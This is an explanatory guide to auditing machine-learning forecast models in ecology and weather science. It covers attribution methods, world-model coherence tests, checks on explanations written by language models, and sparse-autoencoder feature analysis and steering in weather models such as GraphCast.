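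The researchers concluded that the model relies on the seals' outlines rather than on their surroundings, but their tests support the claim about outlines better than the claim about surroundings. Covering a seal shows that the detection depends on the seal. Testing the effect of the surroundings would require keeping the seal and changing the ice. The model also mistook a patch of black ice for a seal, with a confidence of 0.58, so a dark shape that roughly resembles a seal can be enough for a detection.

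Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a photograph with a blank patch looks unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may drop partly because the image is strange. The same difficulty applies to any edited input. Blanking out an equally large patch of empty ice would be a useful control. An auditor of a satellite-based pond model could do the same with two copies of an image, replacing the nearby wood with ordinary grassland in one and an equally large, irrelevant field with grassland in the other.

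### Ecological limits

For some inputs, an ecologist knows roughly what the forecast has to be. Water at 45°C would kill any newt, so the forecast for a pond that hot should be close to zero. The forecast should also be close to zero for a pond that is dry all spring, since newts breed in water.

Limits also apply to forecasts of population size. Suppose another version of the model forecasts how many adult newts a pond will hold next year. The pond has 20 now, each adult can add at most 5 young that reach adulthood within the year, and at most 10 newts arrive from elsewhere. Even if no adult dies, next year's total cannot exceed 20 + 100 + 10 = 130, so a forecast of 400 is impossible whatever the model's accuracy score. Food also limits the population, because a pond with enough prey for 50 adults won't support 130 for long.

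Many species distribution models have no input for prey, so an auditor can't test what happens when the prey disappear. But she can learn from the missing input that the forecast relies on the assumption that food will keep varying with shade, land cover and the other inputs as it did during the surveys.

Other checks don't require any knowledge of ecology. The probability that newts will occupy a pond in both 2029 and 2030 can't be higher than the probability for 2030 alone. If the software converts units properly, it should give the same forecast for a pond whether the pond's area is recorded in square metres or hectares.

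For the ecological checks, the auditor needs limits from laboratory or field studies that the builders did not use for training. Otherwise she may only be comparing the model with its own training data. She also has to choose realistic values. A model that passes at 45°C can still be badly wrong at 24°C, which may matter more to the planners' decision, and a failure at 45°C has no consequence for 2030 if no pond in the district will get that hot. The most informative tests use conditions just beyond those in the surveys, within the range that the forecast expects. The biological limits are also less certain in that range. For example, eggs and adults may tolerate different temperatures.

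### A template from weather forecasting

Weather researchers have gone further and run whole experiments in a learned model. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather, a deep-learning model of the global atmosphere, had learned how air moves or only which weather maps tend to follow which. Its developers had trained it on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2017, without building in physical laws.

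They started from a seasonal average of the atmosphere, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. Left alone, the model would change even this average state, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, N is one step of the model, x̄ is the average state, and f is an extra push such as steady heating. The state does not change without a disturbance, so if the researchers add a disturbance in one place, it causes every change that follows.

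In the model, the effects of a local disturbance spread outwards at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training ruled that out. In one experiment they lowered the pressure surface in the middle atmosphere over one area and left the air at rest. After an hour the wind was blowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second, and after three hours at about 10. It turned clockwise, and by six hours it blew nearly along the pressure contours, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere.

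In another experiment, the researchers placed areas of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic in late summer. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals did not intensify, but stronger ones quickly grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from a strong one, it decayed. The two remaining experiments, on tropical heating and winter storms over the North Pacific, also gave the patterns meteorologists expected.

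Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model encodes realistic physics. Their evidence is good but rather informal. They chose the experiments subjectively, judged the results against published theory and observations, and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. The results match theory and observations mostly in the kind of behaviour and less in exact amounts.

To test an ecological model, an auditor could start with a landscape where the forecast is steady and newts live in only one valley. She adds newts to one empty pond and runs the model forward. Newts travel on foot, so the predicted probability of finding them should rise at neighbouring ponds first and at distant ones years later. If it rises at a pond 40 km away in the first year, the model is not simulating the spread of newts realistically. She could then vary the number of newts added, since a handful should die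 out more often than a hundred. She could also repeat the run with the ponds dry every spring. For a deforestation model, she could add a single clearing to intact forest and see where the predicted risk rises.

Such experiments need a model that runs forward in steps. Many species distribution models instead calculate a probability directly from a pond's conditions, so an auditor can only change inputs such as the distance to the nearest occupied pond. Ecologists also know how fast newts should spread much less precisely than meteorologists know how wind should turn. An auditor could get around this by running the same experiment in a process-based model and checking whether the learned model's result falls within the range that model produces. Agreement would be reassuring, although both models could share a mistake.

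### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

People who want a quick answer tend to skip experiments and ask for an attribution, which gives each input a share of the prediction. The best-known kind, and the one that the SHAP software on INPE's list approximates, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

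F is the set of all inputs, |F| is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every subset S of F that excludes i. The formula gives the average change in the prediction when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs.

f(S) is hard to compute because most models can't run with inputs missing. One option is to set a missing input to its average, 0. For the warm, low pond, x and y are both 1 and both models give a score of 1, while an average pond scores 0. Model A gives 1 with temperature alone and 0 with elevation alone, so temperature's share is 1 and elevation's is 0. Model B gives one half with either input alone, so each input's share is one half, and both models' shares match their formulas.

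The other option is to predict as well as possible from whatever inputs remain. Since x has always equalled y, either one alone is enough to predict a score of 1. Temperature therefore contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, for an average of one half, and so does elevation. Models A and B get the same Shapley values, so the values can't be used to distinguish them. This option describes what can be learned from the inputs about ponds like those in the surveys. The first option describes the model's formula, but it requires running the model on inputs for ponds that have never existed. Shapley values in an audit report are therefore hard to interpret unless the auditors explain how they handled missing inputs.

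MaskSDM takes the second approach. With 61 inputs there are more than two billion billion possible sets, so Zbinden and colleagues estimated the values from a sample. For six groups of inputs, they could calculate them exactly. They divided up the model's accuracy as well as its individual predictions. The full model scored 42.6 points above guessing, and the groups' shares of this were:

| Group of inputs | Share of accuracy, in points of AUC |
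|---|---|
| Climate | 9.31 |
| Longitude and latitude | 8.90 |
| Soil | 8.18 |
| Survey plot records, such as plot area and vegetation cover | 7.02 |
| Topography | 4.73 |
| Human influence | 4.45 |

With climate data alone, MaskSDM scored 41.8 points above guessing. The method attributes only 9.31 points to climate because location and soil carry much of the same information, and it splits the credit among the three. The table therefore doesn't show that climate matters only slightly more than soil.

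The single-input values are more useful for finding oddities. The area of the survey plot scored 1.06, higher than the soil's organic carbon at 0.94. Larger plots contain more species, so part of the model's accuracy comes from how botanists surveyed. The direction a slope faces scored zero, which surprised the researchers. They checked their data, then suggested that the measurements were too noisy to help. They warn that none of these values shows what causes a plant to grow somewhere.

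### Where attributions go wrong

Testing an attribution method requires a case where the right answer is known. Mamalakis and colleagues (2022) built one in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, using a neural network that classified images containing circular and square frames. They set up the task so that every pixel in a circular frame counted in favour of one class and every pixel in a square frame counted against it. They could then check whether a method found the right pixels and gave them the right sign. They point out that a network only approximates the rule it learns, so even a perfect attribution method would not match the intended answer exactly. The network therefore has to be very accurate before anyone can blame the attribution method for a mismatch.

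An auditor can apply this idea by inventing newt records for the district's real ponds from a rule she wrote, for example that newts depend only on shade. She then trains the same kind of model on those records and applies the attribution method that the builders used. If the method credits distance to woodland, which was not in her rule, she has reason to distrust its results on the real model.

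The results on seals varied with the choice of method. Zhou and colleagues applied three methods to the same detector and checked whether the pixel each ranked highest lay inside the box that people had drawn around a seal. It did for 95 percent of the boxes with one method, 92 percent with another and 70 percent with the third. The boxes are only a rough standard, because if a detector relied on the ice, an accurate heatmap would highlight the ice instead. Bent and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which look right to an expert, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model used. A heatmap on the seal's body is plausible, but checking whether it is faithful requires a test such as covering the body.

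Attributions also depend on the baseline, the input used for comparison. In the picture test, the signs are correct only relative to a blank image. A pond with a temperature of 1 gets a positive share for temperature when compared with an average pond at 0, and a negative share when compared with a hot pond at 2. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a paper on attribution in the geosciences, makes this point in its title. When planners write that a pond scored low "because of" its isolation, the auditor should ask which pond they compared it with.

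A correctly calculated attribution may not show how a forecast would change if an input changed. Suppose model C's score rises steadily with temperature, from 0 at the average temperature to 1 at this pond's temperature. Model D's score also starts at 0, but it rises to 1.5 and then falls to 1 at this pond's temperature. Temperature is the only input, so both attributions give it a share of +1. But a little more warming would raise C's forecast and lower D's.

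Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their result covers methods whose shares add up to the difference between the prediction and its baseline, and whose shares for a sum of models equal the sum of the shares for each model. Shapley values meet both conditions. If the family of possible models is flexible enough, then for any set of shares and any behaviour on inputs close to the pond's, it includes a model with both. So someone who sees only the shares can do no better than guess whether a small rise in temperature would raise or lower the forecast. The theorem does not show that shares are often this uninformative in practice, and two queries to the model would be enough to find out which way the forecast moves.

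The theorem assumes complicated models, but correlated inputs can also make attributions fail for simple ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make ordinary attributions fail for very simple functions, and recommends giving one share to the whole group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that under such correlation no ranking of inputs can be faithful to the model, stable and complete. In the pond example, Model A uses only temperature, but a model that used only elevation would fit the surveys just as well. A faithful ranking would put temperature first for Model A and elevation first for the other model. A ranking that stays the same whenever the builders retrain will therefore be wrong for one of these models unless it leaves the two inputs tied.

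The preprint also gives a formula for the ratio in which boosted trees, the kind of model behind INPE's forecast, divide credit between two correlated inputs. The ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, one input would get about five times as much credit as the other, although the preprint adds an empirical correction that changes this figure. An auditor can check a particular model by having it retrained ten times from different random starts. If distance to roads and distance to past clearing keep swapping places in the ranking of inputs by credit, the builders should report them as one group.

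Weather services face the same problem when they decide which observations to pay for. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) suggest that importance scores can help show what a satellite or a network of stations contributes, but advise against basing the decision on those scores alone, because the same prediction may have several explanations.

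### Tests for a coherent world model

The tests so far examine one input at a time, so a model could pass many of them and still lack a consistent picture of the district. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such a picture of the streets of Manhattan, where the layout is known exactly.

Researchers trained neural networks on turn-by-turn taxi directions to predict each next turn between a given start and destination. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and one network found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. These results alone did not show that the networks had learned the map.

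On any real map, two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same place have the same onward routes open to them. The researchers then scored how well each network's output fit this rule, with 1 as perfect. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Same-corner score | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours at 10 percent of turns |
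|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The networks trained on efficient routes broke down as soon as a detour forced them off those routes. The one trained on random wandering had seen many more unusual situations and coped well, although the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions still contained impossible streets. So failing half of the same-corner tests did it little harm at this level of detours. A later paper, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), trained networks on the same taxi data with a different objective and reached 0.71 on a similar same-corner test, so the training objective matters too.

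Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why good predictions prove little about a model's reasoning. Players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand places high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full. Ecological forecasts can be easy in the same way. If most ponds with newts still have them the following year, a model can predict next year well with almost no representation of what keeps newts alive.

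The same-corner test can also be applied to ponds. Suppose one pond has had newts for decades and another lost its newts and got them back five years ago, but today the two have the same number of newts, the same ages and the same habitat. Their forecasts for 2030 should match. Two ponds that both count as "occupied" should get different forecasts if one has plenty of young newts and the other only a few old adults. The auditor must be more careful here than in Manhattan, because a corner and a destination describe a taxi's situation completely, but nobody records everything about a pond. A past extinction may be a sign of a disease that is still present, in which case the forecasts for the first two ponds should differ.

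In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model carries over to a new task. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's laws, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

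The researchers used a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's force predictions for five different samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's law of gravity. One formula depended on a single mass and not on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law each time.

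The study turns this into a general test. The researchers invent many small datasets in which the outcome depends only on the true state of the system, adapt the model to each one, and check whether it treats cases with the same state the same way. They tried the test on networks trained to play the board game Othello, whose first choice of move was legal about 90 percent of the time. These networks often reconstructed only as much of the board as they needed to find the legal moves. Networks that did better on the test also learned new tasks about the board more easily, which suggests the test measures something useful.

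These failures are consistent with Pangu-Weather's success because the two tests were different. Hakim and Masanam had Pangu-Weather predict the next state of the atmosphere, as it usually does, but from an unusual starting point. The orbit network's orbits remained accurate throughout, but it failed when it had to produce a quantity it had never been trained on.

An auditor should worry most where builders adapt a foundation model to a task far from its original training. A model trained to fill in hidden parts of satellite images may represent only as much of a wood as that task requires, and leave out the damp ground under the trees where newts spend the winter. To test the embeddings, she could invent outcomes that depend only on, say, canopy cover and pond depth, fit the usual small model to a few ponds, and check whether other ponds with the same cover and depth get the same predictions.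 If they don't, the embeddings are a poor basis for that kind of rule, but the newt forecast could still be right, since newts may depend on other things.

### Explanations written by language models

A planning office may send a resident a fluent paragraph instead of a table of Shapley values. Language models can now write such paragraphs from a few numbers, and the text can be more detailed than the analysis behind it.

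*From Images to Insights* (Zhou and Ryo, 2025) describes a system that takes a photograph of a plant or animal and explains why the species lives where it does. The system identifies the species, collects up to 1,000 sightings and adds random background points in place of true absences. It infers how 19 climate variables depend on one another, picks five and estimates how each affects the chance of finding the species. It then prompts a language model, Llama 3.3, to explain the most likely ecological mechanism behind each effect.

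For a wild bee, the system's fixed template reported that large daily temperature swings moderately reduced its presence. The language model's version attributed this to limits in the bee's ability to regulate its temperature. That may be true, but none of the 19 variables measures this ability, so the explanation came from the language model. A reader can't tell which parts of the text are based on the estimates and which the language model added. Zhou and Ryo describe the work as an early pilot on two species. They compare the two kinds of text but do not report testing whether the added reasons match what drives their estimates.

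An auditor can treat each sentence in the letter as a claim about the model and test it. Suppose one says that a pond's probability is 0.15 because the pond is isolated. If that is true, the probability should rise when the nearest occupied pond is closer, so she changes the distance from 4 km to 400 metres and runs the model again. If the result is 0.16, isolation explains almost none of the low probability. If adding woodland raises the probability to 0.45, the letter should have mentioned woodland. If distance is not among the model's inputs, directly or through something like an embedding, the sentence can't describe how the model reached its result.

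One failed test doesn't always refute a sentence in the model's reasoning. The pond may be both isolated and full of fish that eat newt larvae, and either could be enough to keep the probability low. Changing isolation alone would then have no effect, so the auditor should also change both together. The changes should be realistic but large enough to matter.

She can also test the language model that writes the explanations by giving it the same pond with a false forecast, 0.85 instead of 0.15. If it explains just as confidently why the pond is ideal for newts, its explanations follow whatever number it receives and are no evidence about the pond model.

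A language model's knowledge of ecology makes this problem harder to notice. In *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?*, Dorm, Millard and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on tasks that included predicting where species are present, drawing range maps, and answering questions about threats to species and the traits of birds and mammals. Both models are now old, and newer ones may know more. But better ecological knowledge would make their explanations more plausible without making them more faithful to the reasoning behind the forecast.

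Sometimes the language model makes the forecast itself and writes out its reasoning first. The written steps are output too and may not match the computation that produced the forecast, so the auditor has to check whether the forecast depends on them. If the reasoning behind a pond forecast cites a particular fact, she can change that fact in the description given to the model and see whether the forecast changes. She can also describe the same pond in two ways, for example with the facts in a different order, and see whether the forecast stays the same.

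Two studies give reason to try the second test. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of statements left exactly the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what could come next, and scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Yan and colleagues (2025) found that language models also made inconsistent predictions when the same molecule was written in different ways. Both studies tested earlier models on other subjects, so an auditor can't infer from them how often a current model would be inconsistent about ponds. She could find out in an afternoon by giving the model two descriptions of each of twenty ponds.

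## Looking inside the model

An auditor can change the model's inputs for a pond and see how the forecast responds, but she can only test the changes she thinks of. With white-box access, she can also examine the model's intermediate computations and may find things she didn't expect. She records the model's internal activity, splits it into features, matches the features to known things, and alters one feature to see whether the forecast changes. Researchers developed these methods mainly for language models, but the most complete examples for forecasts of the natural world come from weather models.

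### Splitting internal activity into features

Suppose the pond model is a deep network that reads a satellite image of each pond's surroundings, and one of its middle layers turns the image into 512 numbers. The auditor runs the model on every pond in the district and saves these numbers. She doesn't need newt surveys for this step, so she can include ponds that nobody has visited.

Researchers call each of the 512 numbers a neuron. A single neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things, such as woodland, shadows and dark water. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network can still represent each of these things with its own direction, which is a particular combination of all 512 numbers. The network can have far more than 512 directions if only a few are in use at any one pond.

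A sparse autoencoder searches for those directions. It rewrites the original list, h, as a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z:

z = TopK(W₁(h − b))

ĥ = W₂z + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b is a fixed offset, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The matching entry of z, called the feature's activation, measures how strongly the feature is present. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt list, ĥ, as close as possible to h.

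Another common version has no fixed k. It sets negative entries to zero and adds a penalty for activation to the training error:

Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding h, and λ sets how strongly training favours few and small activations.

A layer with only two numbers shows how the penalty works. Suppose woodland has the direction (1, 0), grassland (0, 1) and reeds (0.6, 0.8), and the layer's numbers for one pond are (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could describe this pond as 1.2 of woodland plus 1.6 of grassland, for a total activation of 2.8, or as 2 of reeds, for a total of 2. Both descriptions rebuild the numbers exactly, but the penalty favours reeds because the total is lower. The reeds description is right only if the pond model uses a direction for reeds.

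The auditor chooses how many features the autoencoder has and how many can be active at once. With more active features, the autoencoder rebuilds h more accurately, but each pond's description becomes longer and harder to read.

### Matching features to known things

The autoencoder's features have numbers but no names. The auditor can start by looking at the ponds where a feature is most active and asking what they have in common. A stricter method is to fit a probe to labelled cases:

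p = σ(a·zⱼ + c)

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j, p is the estimated probability that the thing is present, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing a and c.

Scoring a probe takes care if the thing is rare. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, or nodes. Suppose a cyclone covers four of them. A probe that never signals a cyclone is right at 99.99 percent of the nodes and useless. The F1 score avoids this problem because it ignores the nodes that the probe correctly leaves empty:

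F1 = 2 · found / (2 · found + missed + false alarms)

| Probe | Found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never signals | 0 | 4 | 0 | 99.99% | 0 |
| Signals at four nodes, two of them correct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 0.5 |
| Signals everywhere | 4 | 0 | 40,958 | 0.01% | 0.0002 |

The first two probes have the same accuracy because each makes four mistakes, but only one finds any part of the cyclone. A probe for a protected newt that lives in 1 percent of ponds would also need a score that captures this difference.

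### What researchers found in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied all of these steps to GraphCast in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state and its state six hours earlier. It converts the weather map into 512 numbers at each node of its mesh, updates them in 16 layers, and converts the result back into a map.

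The researchers ran one prediction for every six hours of about 40 years of reconstructed weather, starting in 1979. They saved the list of numbers at every node, which produced 2.39 billion lists for each layer. They concentrated on layer 8, in the middle of the model, and trained autoencoders of several sizes. Their main results come from an autoencoder with 4,096 features, of which at most 32 can be active at a node.

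Many features followed the time of day or the season. One was active over dry land in the early morning, and another followed the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Two features tracked sea ice extent through the year, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice data. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest the model derives sea ice extent from other variables, but say they have shown only a correlation.

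A simpler possibility is that the feature only marks the polar winter, and so rises and falls with the ice. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast also receives information about time and position, which would make this possible. Researchers could check in years with unusually little ice for the season, when a feature that followed only the calendar would stay at its normal level.

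Other features had little to do with the weather and instead matched GraphCast's own mesh, where some nodes have long-range connections and others don't. MacMillan and Ouellette call these features undesirable for anyone interpreting the model, but leave open whether they harm its forecasts. Finding a similar feature in the pond model would be useful to an auditor. If a feature followed the edges of the satellite tiles, for example, she could compare the forecasts for similar ponds on either side of an edge.

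The researchers also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, which had learned nothing. Its features had daily and seasonal cycles too, because the weather data going into the model have those cycles. A feature that follows the seasons is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about them. The trained model's most active features resembled weather patterns, though, while most of those from the untrained copy marked particular regions of the globe. The researchers judged this by eye and did not report how well the untrained copy's features detected cyclones, which would have been a stronger test.

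### The cyclone feature

For storms, MacMillan and Ouellette used labels from an earlier crowdsourced project, in which people marked cyclones and other extreme weather on maps. They tested the features on the years 2019 to 2021. The best cyclone feature had an F1 score of 0.48, close to the score of the probe above, which finds two of four nodes. The feature was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones occur, and it followed individual storms.

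The best single neuron scored only 0.01. The researchers had 4,096 autoencoder features to choose from and only 512 neurons, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The autoencoders helped much less for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. One neuron scored 0.30, higher than one of the autoencoders. For blocking, in which a weather system stalls for days, no feature scored above 0.1. GraphCast may still represent blocking, because the information could be spread over several features or be in another layer.

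In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with five autoencoders trained from different random starts, using 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Every autoencoder had a feature that matched the cyclones' positions, but the feature was different each time, and the median F1 score of the matching feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. In one autoencoder, it scored only 0.027 higher than the next-best feature. An auditor who trains a single autoencoder could therefore report one feature as a pond model's woodland feature when another run would have divided woodland among several.

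The match also depended on the stage of the storm. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, one feature's F1 score reached 0.846 when the storm was strong, but was low while the storm was forming and again near its end. So a feature that detects strong cases well can still miss weak ones, which in ecology might be the small populations that planners most need to know about.

Liu and colleagues point out that these scores show that a feature corresponds to a phenomenon, not that the model uses it. GraphCast could contain a feature that detects cyclones well but has no effect on its forecasts. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the forecasts change.

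### Strengthening and weakening a hurricane

MacMillan and Ouellette changed the cyclone feature in the middle of a forecast. Their method amounts to replacing the list h at each node with

h′ = h + γ · z · w

where w is the feature's direction, z is its activation at that node and γ is the size of the change. With γ = 0.1, the feature becomes 10 percent stronger. Everything else in the layer stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Where the feature is inactive, z is 0 and nothing changes, so the method acts on storms that the model has already detected.

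The researchers started GraphCast from 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly, and ran it forward for 40 steps, or ten days, making the same change to the feature at every step. Strengthening the feature by 5 or 10 percent produced a stronger hurricane, with faster winds and lower pressure. Weakening it by 5, 10 or 50 percent produced a weaker one. In all these runs, the storm kept roughly the same path and died down after reaching land. When they strengthened the feature by 50 percent, however, the storm grew out of control and became physically unrealistic. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

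A changed forecast could still show a storm that can't exist, so the researchers compared the results with physical laws. One check was conservation of mass, which links the horizontal flow of air to its rise and fall. Another was hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure at each height supports the weight of the air above. The most specific check concerned the winds around the eye of the hurricane, where the inward force from the pressure difference should match the effects of rotation:

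g · ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f·v

The left side is gravity, g, times the slope of a pressure surface, where Z is the surface's height and r is the distance from the eye. On the right, v is the wind speed around the eye and f reflects the Earth's rotation.

Suppose the wind is blowing at 50 metres per second 50 km from the eye, and f is 0.00007 per second. The right side is 0.05 + 0.0035 = 0.0535. If the wind rises by 10 percent to 55 metres per second, the right side rises to about 0.064, so the pressure surface must steepen by about 20 percent. A model that only strengthened the winds would be unlikely to steepen the pressure surface by the right amount. When the feature was changed moderately in GraphCast, the winds calculated from the pressure field stayed close to the forecast winds.

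The other two checks also gave good results for most changes, but hydrostatic balance is a less exact standard. Even GraphCast's training data depart from it slightly, and the balance is likely to fail near a hurricane.

The experiment shows that the feature affects the forecast strength of hurricanes. The physical checks are harder to interpret because, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge, GraphCast may be repairing the disturbed state in its later layers. If so, the realistic result would reveal little about the feature itself. They don't claim to have explained how GraphCast predicts hurricanes, which would require tracing the features that drive this one. They also didn't analyze the numbers that GraphCast stores on the connections between nodes, and they say that studying one model can't show that readable features emerge whenever a model predicts well.

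### Features with thresholds

In a standard autoencoder, every feature is inactive below some level and then rises in a straight line. Many natural processes don't work like that. For example, a pond may be suitable at any depth above 30 centimetres and useless below it.

Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that training fits separately for each feature. Cheon tested this design, called KAN-SAE, on a weather model named SONNY and compared it with a standard autoencoder of the same size. Both autoencoders were trained on the same 3.6 million lists of 384 numbers, drawn from 500 days in 2016 and 2017.

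| Measure | KAN-SAE | Standard autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features in use, out of 1,024 | 975 | 566 |
| Share of the variation in the layer's numbers that it rebuilds | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Pairs of features with a correlation stronger than 0.3 | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| Distance of the best feature's peak from the June 2019 heatwave in Europe | 2° | 51° |
| Distance of the best feature's peak from Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018 | 3° | 3° |

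The difference in the number of features in use is hard to interpret because the two counts follow different rules. A standard feature counts if it is ever active, while a KAN-SAE feature counts if its curve is large enough. Cheon set the cut-off for curve size after looking at how the sizes were distributed, and acknowledges that it needs a better justification. The heatwave result is more interesting, since the standard autoencoder's closest match was over the Middle East. But both designs found the typhoon equally well, so the curves may help only with some phenomena.

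Cheon then added the heatwave feature's direction to SONNY's internal activity at different strengths during forecasts for 25 to 29 June 2019. At the greatest strength, the next day's forecast was 1.42°C warmer on average across Europe and more than 3°C warmer in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula, with almost no change outside the region. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the strength used.

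Cheon takes this proportionality as a sign that the feature measures heatwave intensity, but the evidence is weak because a smooth model usually responds in proportion to a small push in any direction. Pushes of the same size in random directions would show whether the heatwave direction is special. The experiments also covered only forecasts for days that were already hot. According to the abstract, such experiments confirmed the typhoon feature too, but the paper presents results only for the heatwave feature.

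### Finding a direction without an autoencoder

If an auditor already knows what she is looking for, she can find its direction by comparing two groups of cases. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, did this with Walrus, a foundation model trained on simulations of fluids and other physical systems. They chose simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other. In 18 of them the fluid formed vortices, and in 10 it stayed smooth. The researchers averaged Walrus's internal activity over each group, just before the stage that produces the output, and took the difference:

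Δ = average activity with vortices − average activity without

They then added or subtracted multiples of Δ from the model's activity while it was running. When they subtracted Δ from a flow with two large vortices, the vortices faded, and faded more as the strength rose from 0.3 to 1.0. Walrus predicts how the fluid changes from one moment to the next, so the intervention could have left the flow as smooth as it began just by suppressing all change. To test this possibility, the researchers added Δ to a smooth flow. At low strengths they saw slight disturbances, and at about 0.4 to 0.5 they saw well-formed vortices.

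The same method produced a direction for diffusion, which blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and one for speed, which made a vortex form earlier or later.

The vortex direction also affected simulations of other physical systems after the researchers averaged out its spatial pattern. In a simulation of two gases, it created more rotation, especially along shock fronts, where physicists would expect it. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, which has no fluid vortices, it turned moving spots into spirals. Walrus may therefore have a general representation of rotation.

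Fear and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the altered flows are physically possible. They judged the flows mainly by looking at images, while MacMillan and Ouellette calculated force balances. When a smooth flow was far from forming vortices by itself, creating them took such a strong push that the pressure and velocity became completely unrealistic. In one test, subtracting the vortex direction inverted the pressure pattern instead of flattening it.

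For the pond model, the auditor could average the model's activity separately for ponds beside woodland and ponds in the open, then add the difference to the activity for an open pond and see whether the predicted probability of newts rises. This difference will include the effect of anything else that varies between the groups. If the woodland ponds are higher up, she will be testing elevation as well, so she should choose groups that match on everything else she can measure.

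Applying the same change to a feature throughout a forecast may also be the wrong intervention. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026) examines a fluid model that predicted vortices of the right shape at the wrong time. Scaling individual features or holding them fixed either did nothing or made the forecast worse, sometimes much worse. Shifting pairs of features together helped, because each pair described one cycle. This reduced the error by 26.1 percent with a sparse autoencoder's features, but by only 4.1 percent with the raw neurons. Some animal populations also rise and fall in cycles, so an auditor who scales one feature in a model of such a population and sees no useful effect may have chosen the wrong intervention.

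Beylich and colleagues turn the activity after each layer of a weather model into a weather map, without using features. They use a fitted formula to convert the activity into the form that the model's final stage takes as input, then run that stage to produce the map. In GraphCast and two other models, the early layers mostly changed large-scale patterns, and later ones added finer detail. An auditor could read the pond model's provisional probability after each layer in the same way. If it dropped from 0.6 to 0.15 at one layer, she would know to look for the reason there.

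### Species and ecosystem models

Few published studies look inside the models that forecast species or ecosystems. The approach is recent even for weather models, where *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) describes it as not yet extensively applied.

The closest ecological studies mostly examine representations without changing them. *STELLAR*, a species distribution model from 2026, represents each species as a list of numbers. Its developers took 100 random species, reduced their lists to points on a flat plot and sorted the points into eight clusters. They report that the clusters match ecological traits, such as living in wetlands or forests. This suggests that the lists capture those traits, but the sorting method returns as many clusters as the user requests, and a plot can't show whether the model uses the traits to make predictions. *Hybrid Spatial Representations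 for Species Distribution Modeling* (2024) inspects representations in a similar way, using an older technique for separating mixed signals.

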